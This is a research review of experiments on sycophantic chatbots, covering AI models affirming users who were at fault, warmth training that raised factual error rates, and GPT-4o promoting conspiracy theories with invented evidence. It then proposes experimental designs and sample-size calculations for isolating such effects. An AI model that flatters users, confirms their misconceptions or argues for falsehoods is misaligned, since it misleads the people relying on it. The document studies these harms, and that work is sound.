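In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often AI agrees with users about their own behavior. Across 11 language models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

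Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four such posts and read a single reply. In the third, participants talked with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the researchers made the replies. The sycophantic replies were GPT-4o's own defences of the writer. For the critical replies, GPT-4o rewrote its defence to say that the writer was in the wrong, using a human commenter's arguments but keeping its own style. In the live chats, the researchers instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the opposite. The written replies therefore matched in style, but the sycophantic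 and critical replies differed in content in all three experiments.

The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic replies than after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reply, neutral or human-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Written reply, labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
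| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the first and third experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI 6 to 9% more than the critical one and were 13% more willing to use it again. The effect on trust was much smaller than the effect on people's conviction that they were right.

These differences don't show that agreement made anyone surer than before, because nobody received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues left out that comparison because people often took neutral replies as mild approval. We can estimate the average ratings from the percentage increases in the paper. On a seven-point scale of how right they thought they were, people who got a sycophantic reply averaged about 5.1 to 5.3 across the three experiments, while those who got a critical reply averaged about 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2.

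Agreement may therefore have left people about where they started, while criticism made them reconsider. If so, agreement would do harm by failing to correct people rather than by giving them a new false belief. This would also explain why the live chat had the smallest effect, since people are probably harder to persuade that they were wrong in their own quarrels than in imaginary ones.

A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt. Neither did labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI, even though people trusted it more when they thought a person had written it. Agreement had a similar effect under both labels, which suggests that its effect doesn't depend on the adviser being a machine. Judging by the width of the reported intervals, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference of half a point.

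### One-sided facts and flattery

Political opinions offer a better test of what agreement adds, because researchers can have a comparison group chat about something else. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that did this, with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the groups in the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o about either gun control or cats and dogs. For gun control, the chatbot had instructions to validate the person's view, instructions to challenge it, or no special instructions.

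The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while disagreeable chatbots did the reverse. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the standard models, without special instructions, had no effect on attitudes.

The sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots argued opposite sides, so they differed in content as well as in agreement. A third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, separated facts from validation by having some chatbots give facts about the topic and others only validate or disagree. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

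This is some of the best evidence on why agreeing with users changes their beliefs, and it suggests that most of the change came from one-sided facts, which an opinion column could also present. Validation is more specific to chatbots, but it mostly affected enjoyment, much as human cues seem to affect liking more than belief.

Validation could still do harm if people return to a chatbot they enjoy and receive more one-sided facts. They may not notice that the facts are one-sided, since participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

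### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Conlon and Schwardmann asked whether people do worse with a sycophantic adviser than with none. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without a chat, after talking with an ordinary chatbot, or after talking with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

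The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic too, giving 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet after the chats, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people who had no chat. If people had simply absorbed the slant, their choices should have ended up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in the field, and 82% had expected the chats to push people apart.

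The extra sycophancy weakened the convergence (p < .001), but people exposed to it did not end up significantly further apart than those who had no chat (p = .34).

The ordinary chatbot seems to have helped by giving people information. On tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. People's choices also converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more objective facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, so flattery misleads them only when there is more of it than usual. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others (p = .02).

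The two chatbots differed in content here too. Most of the decisions had no false answer for people to believe, so the experiment is better evidence about advice than about factual errors. A person who asks for help with an investment may get several useful considerations along with the slant, but the woman with the cold needs one fact, which an agreeable chatbot gets wrong.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, which differs from Cheng and colleagues' results on what people prefer. But Cheng and colleagues compared sycophancy with outright disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with a chatbot that was already fairly agreeable. People may well prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than they usually get.

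### Mistaken ideas about a faulty program

Sycophancy is most relevant to overreliance when a user brings a mistaken idea to a task that has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts to repair two programs that trained simple prediction models. The researchers had planted four mistakes in each program. The students used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other.

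Both chatbots received a description of any misconception in the student's question. The less sycophantic one tended to correct it, while the other had instructions to go along with it. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The sample was small, but the difference of about 44 points is clear, with a 95% interval of roughly 17 to 72.

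The two chatbots' answers differed in content by design. When questions contained a misconception, an AI judge found the less sycophantic chatbot's answer more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one's 23% of the time. Students who used the sycophantic chatbot may have done worse simply because they got worse help.

The measures of reliance support that explanation. The students spent about 47% of their time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3% on the other one. But the researchers counted overreliance only when the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, which the less sycophantic chatbot seldom did. When they counted all reliance, good and bad, they found no significant difference between the chatbots (p = .83). The students also rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. They seem to have relied on both to a similar degree but received much worse advice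 from the sycophantic one. No students received the same wrong suggestions without the agreement, for example from a manual, so the experiment can't show whether agreement added anything.

The damage was hard to notice, since 71% of the students detected no difference related to sycophancy. Some noticed a difference but blamed how they had worded their questions. Wording did matter in earlier trials, where the two chatbots behaved alike when students asked open-ended questions about what was wrong with the code. The researchers therefore encouraged participants to start from their own ideas. Asking "What is wrong?" gives a sycophantic chatbot less to agree with than asking "Is this the problem?"

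### How a warm persona can produce errors

A chatbot can agree with mistakes without being instructed to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to be warmer and found that they made more errors. For the training data, they took 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy.

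They then asked the original and warm models the same factual questions.

| Type of question | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

In a statistical model covering all four types, warmth training added 7.4 percentage points to the error rate. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, for instance by asking for the capital of France and adding that it was probably London, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

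After the training, the models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. Three models trained on the same conversations in a cold style had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the original models. Instructing a model to be warm, without training it, also tended to increase errors, but less consistently.

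Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, so a model that learns warmth from human writing may learn this habit too. They also think that people who rate answers during training may reward warmth over correctness. Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. Bo and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew an update to the model in April 2025 because it was too sycophantic. The company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

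Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often a persona produces misinformation, but did not test whether people believed it. Yazan and colleagues studied belief by giving people fixed answers in a warm or neutral manner. In a product, a warm persona may affect both how often misinformation appears and whether people believe it.

Suppose users ask a neutral chatbot and a warm one 1,000 questions each. The neutral chatbot gives 100 wrong answers and the warm one gives 174, so the warm one's error rate is 7.4 percentage points higher. If users accept 50% of the neutral chatbot's errors and 55% of the warm one's, they form 50 false beliefs from the first and about 96 from the second.

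A survey of the two products' users would find nearly twice as many false beliefs among those with the warm chatbot. If those users had accepted only 50% of its errors, they would still have picked up 87 false beliefs. The additional errors therefore account for 37 of the 46 extra false beliefs, and greater acceptance accounts for the other 9. Comparing the products as sold can't separate the effect of more errors from the effect of greater acceptance.

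### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

People can trust AI more after a misleading conversation with it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. In most of the experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

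The first experiment involved 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards.

| Measure | Chatbot argued for the theory | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (0–100) | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Rise in trust in AI (1–7) | +0.52 | +0.37 |
| New information (1–10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Strength of arguments (1–5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| Collaborative manner (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |

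The model persuaded people about equally well whether it argued for or against the theory. Trust in AI rose more when it promoted the theory (p = .028), but the difference was only 0.15 points, or 0.09 standard deviations. The second experiment, with the standard GPT-4o, found a difference of the same size that was not quite significant (p = .078). Pooling all four experiments, the researchers again reported a difference of 0.09, but with higher trust after the conversations against the theory. This contradicts the paper's abstract and its first two experiments, so the sentence reporting the pooled result probably swaps the two groups.

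Most of the rise in trust occurred in both groups. Even people whose theory the chatbot had attacked trusted AI 0.37 points more afterwards. Nobody had a neutral conversation, so it is unclear whether the arguments caused the increase or whether a few minutes with any capable chatbot would have done the same.

Agreement is one possible reason for the extra 0.15 points. Costello and colleagues point out that participants chose theories they found partly credible, so arguing for a theory affirmed their judgement, while arguing against it challenged them. But participants' average belief at the start was 55 out of 100, close to neutral, so a chatbot arguing against the theory agreed with nearly as much of what they thought as one arguing for it. People who firmly believed a theory might have shown a larger difference.

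The content also differed. The promoting chatbot made opposite claims, and people said it told them more that was new to them. Someone could trust AI more because it seemed well informed, whether or not it agreed with them. An article full of surprising claims might make its author seem well informed too.

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Conversations promoting a theory then raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 in the second experiment. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed. When it did argue for the theory, the effect was still about a third smaller than in the second experiment. Since the format and the chatbot's side of the argument were the same, the change in content best explains this reduction. The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can also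 mislead people with carefully chosen true statements.

### Would an agreeable article do the same?

Conlon and Schwardmann cite decades of research on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information in ways that favour what one already believes. A person who thinks antibiotics cure colds will probably find an article that says so more convincing than one that says the opposite. To show that a chatbot adds to this tendency, researchers have to compare the effect of agreement in a chat with its effect in static text.

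Suppose 400 people all believe that antibiotics cure colds. Researchers give 100 of them an article that agrees and 100 an article that disagrees. The other 200 have a chat that either agrees or disagrees, with the same claims and reasons as the matching article. The table shows how many in each group still hold the belief afterwards.

| Format | Source agrees | Source disagrees | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
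| Article | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Chat | 85 | 48 | 37 |

The added effect of the chat is the second difference minus the first:

(85 − 48) − (80 − 50) = 7

An article would have produced the other 30 of the chat's 37 points.

Only part of the 7-point effect is harmful. The agreeing chat left 5 more people with the false belief than the agreeing article did, and the other 2 points come from the disagreeing chat, which corrected 2 more people than the disagreeing article did. A different chatbot might leave 80 people with the false belief when it agrees and 43 when it disagrees. The added effect would still be 7 points, but all of it would come from better corrections. Researchers therefore need to report all four figures as well as the final one.

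They also need a large sample. With 100 people in each group, the 7-point effect has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size, they would need around 1,260 people per group, or about 5,000 in total.

None of the experiments described here made this full comparison. Cheng and colleagues came closest, because some of their participants read a single reply and others had a live chat. Agreement made a larger difference in the single replies than in the live chats, the reverse of what we would expect if conversation strengthened its effect. But the single replies concerned imaginary conflicts and the chats real ones, so the two results aren't comparable. The single replies also addressed the reader personally, unlike an ordinary article.

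There are reasons to expect an effect in either direction. A chatbot's agreement is personal and can seem like the verdict of someone who has considered the user's case. Some of Cheng and colleagues' participants called the sycophantic AI objective or fair when it was only echoing them. But a chatbot may agree only because the user gave an opinion first, whereas an article's writer has never heard the reader's opinion and so agrees independently. People who understand this should give the chatbot's agreement less weight, and Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that regular users may do so.

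Even if agreement is no more persuasive in a chat, people may encounter it there more often. A sycophantic chatbot can agree with two people who hold opposite beliefs, but an encyclopedia can't, because it gives everyone the same answer. Suppose 10% of the articles people find support the belief that antibiotics cure colds, and a chatbot agrees with 30% of the people who believe it. If both formats persuade as well as the articles in the table, 53 of every 100 readers would still hold the belief, compared with 59 of every 100 chatbot users.

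Those 6 extra believers would be due to the chatbot's sycophancy, not its format. The gap would be smaller if people also searched for articles that confirmed their views, as many do. But Bo and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to ask questions that invited confirmation when using a language model than a traditional search engine.

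## What experiments could isolate each factor?

To isolate one factor, researchers would have to give everyone the same answers and change only one feature of the presentation. Random assignment alone doesn't isolate that feature, because a new format also changes what people assume about who produced an answer and how carefully.

### What people infer from a format

Suppose a chatbot tells one group of people that rice left out overnight is safe if you reheat it until it steams, and another group reads the same sentence in an online article. The claim is false, because bacteria in the rice can leave a toxin that survives reheating. The article's readers may assume that an editor checked it, or that a website published it to attract advertising. The chatbot's users may assume that the answer draws on thousands of sources, or that nobody checked it. If one group believes the claim more, the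 reason could be the dialogue or any of these assumptions.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the condition that rules such assumptions out. Let Z be the version a person receives (1 for the chat, 0 for the article), and let B be the person's background beliefs, such as how carefully someone checked the text. The versions are information equivalent if, for every person i,

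B_i(Z = 1) = B_i(Z = 0)

Each person would hold the same background beliefs whichever version they received. Random assignment makes the groups alike before they read anything, but the two versions can still give them different background beliefs afterwards.

Dafoe and colleagues showed how easily this condition fails. They asked 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. When people had no further details, the two groups' beliefs about the country differed significantly on all ten background features the researchers asked about, including its wealth, religion and trade with the United States. Any of those beliefs could have affected whether people supported attacking the country.

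Asking people to think about the scenario abstractly did not help. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences on those and closely related features, but not on others. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided whether a fragile democracy survived. An officer shot at the president, and the country became a dictatorship only if the president died.

A chat experiment could use the same idea by telling everyone that one team wrote all the answers and that a computer picks each answer's format at random. Participants should then infer nothing about the source from the format, but researchers would still have to check this. When Dafoe and colleagues described a lottery for childcare places at a firm, winners and losers still formed somewhat different beliefs about the firm, possibly because winners assumed there were more places. In the chat experiment, researchers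 could ask participants how long the answer took to write, whether anyone reviewed it, and how many of 100 answers from the same source would be wrong. If the chat and article groups differ on these questions, the formats are not information equivalent.

People outside the laboratory do draw conclusions about a source from its format. The announcement removes this effect, so it would be worth running the experiment both with and without it. If the chat added 8 points of false belief without the announcement and 3 points with it, about 5 points would come from what people infer about the source, assuming the announcement does nothing else, such as making people suspicious of every answer.

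### Unintended differences between texts

Some differences between texts don't depend on what readers infer. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer point out that researchers can't change a text's tone without changing its words, and the new words may differ in other ways that matter.

They illustrate this with invented figures on political advertising. Negative advertisements reduce turnout by 8 percentage points on average, and advertisements about policy increase it. But only a quarter of the negative advertisements discuss policy, compared with two-thirds of the others. A simple comparison shows a drop of 10.7 points, even though the researchers assigned the advertisements at random. The extra 2.7 points arise because the negative advertisements discuss policy less often.

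Related features often occur together in natural language. For example, angry reviews also tend to contain profanity (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025, *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text*). Similarly, a warmer answer about rice may also be longer or include praise.

Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles in two leading political science journals that used text as a treatment. Of the 29 survey experiments among them, 66% had results that some other feature of the text could explain, and 97% used only one text per condition. An experiment with one text per condition can't show whether the result would hold for a different text with the same tone.

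Their remedy is to use many texts per condition and measure the features that might interfere. For the rice question, ten writers could each produce a warm and a neutral answer, and coders could record each answer's length, number of reasons and degree of certainty. One writer's quirks would then be unlikely to explain an overall difference. But if every warm version were longer, adding writers would not help, and the researchers would have to lengthen the neutral versions or adjust for length in the analysis. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using language models to make inferences from such texts more reliable.

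### One conversation in several formats

A design based on these principles would separate most of the candidate causes. It starts with, say, 60 everyday questions. Each has a true answer and a false one, matched in number of reasons, certainty and approximate length. Every participant gets true answers to a random half of their questions and false answers to the rest.

One group chats live with a chatbot. Each person receives a topic, such as leftover rice, and asks about it in their own words. Software recognises the question and returns the prewritten answer. If the person asks why, or whether the chatbot is sure, the software returns a prewritten reason or reassurance that supports the same answer.

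Each live conversation then provides the material for the other groups. One person reads the yoked transcript, which appears at the same speed as the original chat. Another reads the chatbot's sentences as an article, a third reads them as excerpts on a search results page, and a fourth reads them as plain text with no sign of where they came from. If the chatbot repeated the claim three times, all the other versions repeat it three times too. A final group answers the questions without reading anything.

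| Comparison | What it is meant to isolate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text and no text | The content effect | Combines the claim with the reasons for it |
| Live chat and yoked transcript | Taking part | Readers get questions they might not have asked |
| Yoked transcript and plain text | The form of a dialogue | Only the transcript includes the user's own words |
| Article and plain text | The look of an article | People also infer a publisher |
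| Search results and article | Division into separate results | Several results can look like several independent sources |

The plain-text group matters because earlier comparisons left open whether chats made errors more believable or articles made them easier to notice. If the transcript and the plain text mislead the same share of people but the article misleads fewer, the difference comes from the article format rather than the chat format.

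The yoked transcript has the most serious weakness. A live user who wants to know about rice from a takeaway can ask about it, but the person who reads that conversation may only ever cook rice at home. If the live user believes the answer more, that could be because it was more relevant to them, not because they took part. To reduce this problem, researchers could ask everyone to write down their question before assigning them to groups, then give each reader a transcript that opens with a similar question. They could also compare readers whose questions matched closely with those whose questions did not. Later questions would still drift from what the reader wanted to know.

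A reader of the transcript also sees how the live user reacted. If the user wrote "Great, I'll have it for lunch," the reader sees another person accept the claim, which may itself be persuasive. The plain text has no such reactions, so researchers should repeat the comparison between transcript and plain text with the user's reactions cut from the transcript.

People may also abandon a live chat more often than a text they only read. When Costello and colleagues compared a dialogue about conspiracy theories with a single message, 5.08% of people dropped out of the dialogue group and 0.82% out of the message group. When the researchers repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind, the dialogue's lead over the message shrank from about 2.9 points to 2.2. In the yoked design, researchers should keep unfinished conversations, pass them on to readers as they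 are, and still ask the people who left for their final answers.

In the search version, if five results from five websites all say that reheated rice is safe, people may reasonably take this as agreement among five sources, which the article did not offer. Attributing every excerpt to one website avoids that problem but makes the page less like a real search.

### Crossing labels, human cues and wording

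Researchers can test other factors in the same experiment by using a factorial design, which randomly assigns each person to one setting of every factor. Two labels (AI or human expert), two manners (a name and a warm style, or neither) and two wordings (polished or clumsy) make eight versions of every answer. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* explains that the analysis of one factor compares everyone who received one setting with everyone who received the other, whatever their settings on the remaining factors. Each person therefore counts in all three comparisons.

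To isolate the effect of labeling a partner as human or AI, an experiment has to vary the label independently of the text. Havin and Kleinman crossed human and AI partners with live and static formats, and told people beforehand which kind of partner they had. They used a different writer or prompt for each set of paragraphs, which makes it less likely that one unusual text produced their results. But people wrote the human paragraphs and a language model wrote the AI ones, so the label and the wording changed together. Presenting the same paragraphs under each label would show how much the label matters.

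Some combinations of format and label are hard to believe. People will be suspicious of a human expert who types 200 words in two seconds, so a live chat with a human label needs a realistic delay, and the AI version needs the same delay. The human label also involves deception, which researchers would have to disclose afterwards. It may be better to vary the label only in static formats, where nobody expects an instant reply.

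Certainty could be a fourth factor. "Safe" and "probably safe" are different claims, so hedged and confident versions should appear equally often in every format.

An average effect across settings may also not apply to the chatbots people use. If nearly all commercial chatbots give polished answers, the effect of warmth in polished answers is more useful to know than its average effect across polished and clumsy ones. Researchers who expect warmth to have different effects in polished and clumsy answers should plan to report its effect in polished answers separately, which requires more participants.

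### Randomising whether the answer agrees

To isolate sycophancy, researchers first need to know what people believe. They could ask about all 60 questions a week beforehand, mixed with unrelated ones so that the topic doesn't stand out. In the main experiment, they would randomly assign each person an answer that agrees or disagrees with what that person said.

As in the antibiotics example, one group would read the same agreeing and disagreeing answers as static text, so researchers could subtract the effect of the claims themselves.

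A second manipulation could keep the claim fixed and vary only whether the chatbot appears to agree with the user. In one version, the chatbot asks what the user thinks and begins its answer with "Yes, you're right." In another, it asks but then gives the same answer without mentioning the user's view. In a third, it gives that answer without asking. In all three versions, the user already thinks the rice is safe and reads that it is. The first two versions differ in whether the user is told they are right, and the last two differ in whether the user has just committed to an opinion.

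Asking about beliefs beforehand could itself change them. Costello and colleagues tested a version of this problem by having some people rate their belief before writing out their evidence instead of after. Belief fell by 10.3 points in that group and 10.9 in the standard one, so the timing seems to have made little difference. But those people already believed a conspiracy theory. Someone with no view about rice may invent one when asked, so the opinion recorded a week earlier may be only a guess.

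People who give an extreme first rating tend to give a less extreme one later, whatever happens in between. The group that reads nothing shows how large this shift is.

### Why measuring a feeling doesn't show what it caused

To test whether a chat raises belief by creating social presence, researchers usually run a mediation analysis on how much presence people report, as Anderl and colleagues did. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) explains why this can't settle the question.

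Let Y(t, m) be a person's belief in format t when they feel presence m, and let M(1) and M(0) be the presence they would feel in a chat and in an article. For someone in a chat, the effect that passes through presence is

Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The first term is the person's belief in the chat. The second is the belief they would have in the same chat if they felt only as much presence as they would from an article. Nobody experiences that second situation, so researchers have to estimate the belief, usually by assuming that presence is as good as random among people who saw the same format and share the same recorded background. That assumption fails if, for example, lonely people both feel more presence and believe more of what they read, and the researchers didn't measure loneliness.

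Imai and colleagues show that when presence and belief are both recorded as yes or no, randomising the format without making the assumption always leaves zero as a possible value for the effect through presence. So the experiment can't show whether presence raises or lowers belief.

Imai and colleagues warn that inference can also fail when one experiment shows that chats increase presence and another shows that presence increases belief. In an invented example, a chat adds 2 points of presence for half of the population, and each point of presence lowers their belief by 1 point. For the other half, a chat adds no presence, but each point of presence would raise belief by 3 points. On average, a chat adds 1 point of presence and each point of presence adds 1 point of belief, which suggests that chats raise belief by 1 point through presence. They lower it by 1 point on average, because the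 only people who feel more presence in a chat are those whom presence makes more sceptical.

A better approach is the parallel design described by Imai and colleagues. Researchers randomise only the format for half of the participants and leave presence to vary naturally. For the other half, they randomise both the format and the level of presence. If chat raises false belief by 8 points in the first half, but by only 5 in the second half whether presence is high or low, then about 3 points of the effect passed through presence.

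That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that presence that researchers create affects belief in the same way as presence that arises by itself. The second is that the effect of presence is the same in both formats for each person, not just on average. Researchers can check only the average.

Researchers can't set a feeling directly. They can only encourage it, for example with a name or a typing indicator, and some people won't respond. For this case, Imai and colleagues propose a variant in which researchers randomly encourage the feeling and draw conclusions about the people whom the encouragement affects. The encouragement must change belief only through the feeling. A first name might meet that condition, but the title "Dr." would not, because it also suggests expertise.

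Researchers can manipulate beliefs more easily than feelings. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes giving only some participants information about the suspected intermediate step. To test whether chats are persuasive because people assume that the system checked many sources, researchers could tell half the participants in each format that the answer came from a single source. Any format effect that persists among those people must come from something other than that assumption.

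### Choosing the outcomes

Stated trust is a poor substitute for reliance, so the main outcome should be an answer with money at stake. To capture the changes in confidence that a simple bonus for correct choices misses, researchers can ask for the probability that the claim is true and pay, for example,

20p × [1 − (r − x)²]

where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Average pay is highest when people state what they really believe, but the incentive is weak. A person who believes 80% but says 60% loses only 0.8p on average.

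Researchers should record whether people check answers instead of asking them afterwards. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log which pages people opened, and put a web search button beside each question. They switched the button from DuckDuckGo to Google after people in a pilot ignored it and went to Google themselves. In a comparison of formats, the same button should appear beside every version, because people are otherwise more likely to click through from a page of search results than from a chat. Logging may make people check more than they would at home, but it should do so in every group.

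The order of the questions also matters. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants saw a fixed question and a chatbot's answer, rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again. Only the first rating can measure how persuasive an error was, because the second measures how people react once they know about it. For the same reason, researchers should not reveal correct answers until participants have answered every question.

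Showing participants equal numbers of true and false answers would let researchers measure discernment (d′) separately from a general readiness to accept claims (c). Retesting participants a week or more later would show whether the format still matters when they may have forgotten the source.

But a delayed test leaves people misinformed in the meantime. That may be acceptable for a false claim about the population of Suriname, but not for one about food poisoning. Researchers could limit the delayed test to harmless claims and correct the dangerous ones immediately. They should also check that the corrections work. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants rated their belief before the conversation, straight after it and again after a debriefing. In one of the experiments, people also wrote a social media post before and after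 the conversation and said how likely they were to share each. This comes closer than belief ratings to measuring whether a false belief would spread.

### How many people and how many claims?

Suppose 40% of people accept a false claim in an article and researchers want to detect an increase to 45% in a chat. For an 80% chance of a significant result at one claim per person, the number of people needed in each group is

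n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55] ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,530

This is many times the size of the groups in most of the experiments on chatbots and static text. The six groups in the design above would need about 9,200 people.

Asking each person about several claims reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because a trusting person tends to accept most of them. If the correlation between a person's answers is 0.2, six false claims shown to one person provide as much information as three shown to separate people, since 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3. Each group would then need about 510 people. However, anyone who notices one error may doubt the rest, so their answers to later claims would no longer measure the same thing.

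A balanced factorial design could test the label, the human cues and the wording in one sample of 3,060 participants, whereas three separate experiments would need about 9,200. With one claim per participant and two settings per factor, every main effect is a comparison of 1,530 people with the other 1,530.

Estimating an interaction takes a much larger sample than estimating a main effect. Suppose human cues add 7.5 points of false belief in a live chat and 2.5 points in static text. Their main effect is the average, 5 points, and the interaction is the difference, also 5 points. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) shows why the same sample can't measure both equally well. The main effect compares two halves of the sample, but the interaction compares differences between four quarters, which doubles the standard error. Reducing the standard error to that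 of the main effect takes four times as many people.

| Effect to detect | Total participants |
|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 points | About 3,100 |
| Interaction of 5 points | About 12,200 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | About 49,000 |

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only about a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If it detects that interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

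The required sample size therefore depends heavily on the shape of the expected interaction, as *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also explains. If human cues added 10 points in a live chat and nothing in static text, the main effect would be 5 points and the interaction 10, and the same 3,100 people could detect either. But no experiment has shown that names or warmth have such different effects in the two formats. According to *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, one trial generally can't do a good job of both testing several factors efficiently and testing their interactions. It makes sense to screen for main effects first, then run a large experiment on the one interaction that seems most important.

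These figures cover only the uncertainty from sampling people, but the effect of a chat may also vary between claims. If the effect averages 5 points, with a standard deviation of 8 between claims, then testing k claims adds a standard error of 8 ÷ √k. With two claims, that is 5.7 points, and even a study with unlimited participants would have only about a 14% chance of detecting an effect that holds for claims in general. With 60 claims, it is about 1 point. The experiment with 1,530 people per group would then have a 68% chance of detecting the effect, and would need about 2,300 per group to restore that chance to 80%.

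Suitable claims are hard to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions from a public collection that two competing chatbots had both answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote the other five. The correct answer to another question changed from Suriname to Guyana soon after the experiment ended. A bank of 60 claims needs facts that won't change and errors that chatbots still make, and researchers should choose the claims before they know which ones produce a format effect.

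### Exclusions that don't depend on the format

Participants who rush or pay no attention add noise, but removing them at the end can undo the random assignment if the format influenced who seemed careless.

Yazan and colleagues excluded people who had both finished in under five minutes and agreed with the chatbot on every question. Agreement was also one of their main outcomes, so this rule could bias the results. Suppose 100 people use a warm chatbot and 100 use a neutral one. Ten people in the warm group and four in the neutral group accept every answer in under five minutes, and everyone else accepts half of the answers. Acceptance is 55% in the warm group and 52% in the neutral group. Excluding the fast accepters leaves 50% in both groups, which removes the 3-point effect. In the actual experiment, 199 of 231 people remained after all the exclusions, so any bias was probably modest.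 This rule would have tended to hide an effect of warmth.

Anderl and colleagues excluded people who had looked up facts, and that too is behaviour a format might change. Checking belongs among the outcomes.

It is safer to run all attention tests before participants see their format and to analyse everyone who passes. Costello and colleagues determined eligibility mainly from what participants wrote and how they rated their belief before the conversation. Checks after the conversation can still show how many people noticed the format, but researchers should not use them to exclude anyone from the main analysis.

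### When the result is no difference

A result that isn't significant may mean that the format has no effect or that the experiment was too small to find one. Researchers can distinguish between these with an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to fall within a range of negligible effects that they set before collecting data.

Suppose a difference of 3 percentage points would matter, and 40% of people really accept the claim in both formats. An experiment would need about 4,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence with the usual 90% confidence interval. Ruling out a difference of 5 points would take about 1,650 per group.

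A Bayes factor can favour "no difference" even when the data are compatible with a sizeable one. In one of Costello and colleagues' comparisons, they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. The Bayes factor favoured "no difference" from the standard dialogue by 9 to 1, but the interval included a loss of 3.7 points, about a third of the standard effect. The comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points. The result is good evidence that the AI could have a large effect without aiming to persuade, but it doesn't show that the aim made no difference.

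### Scripted answers and real conversations

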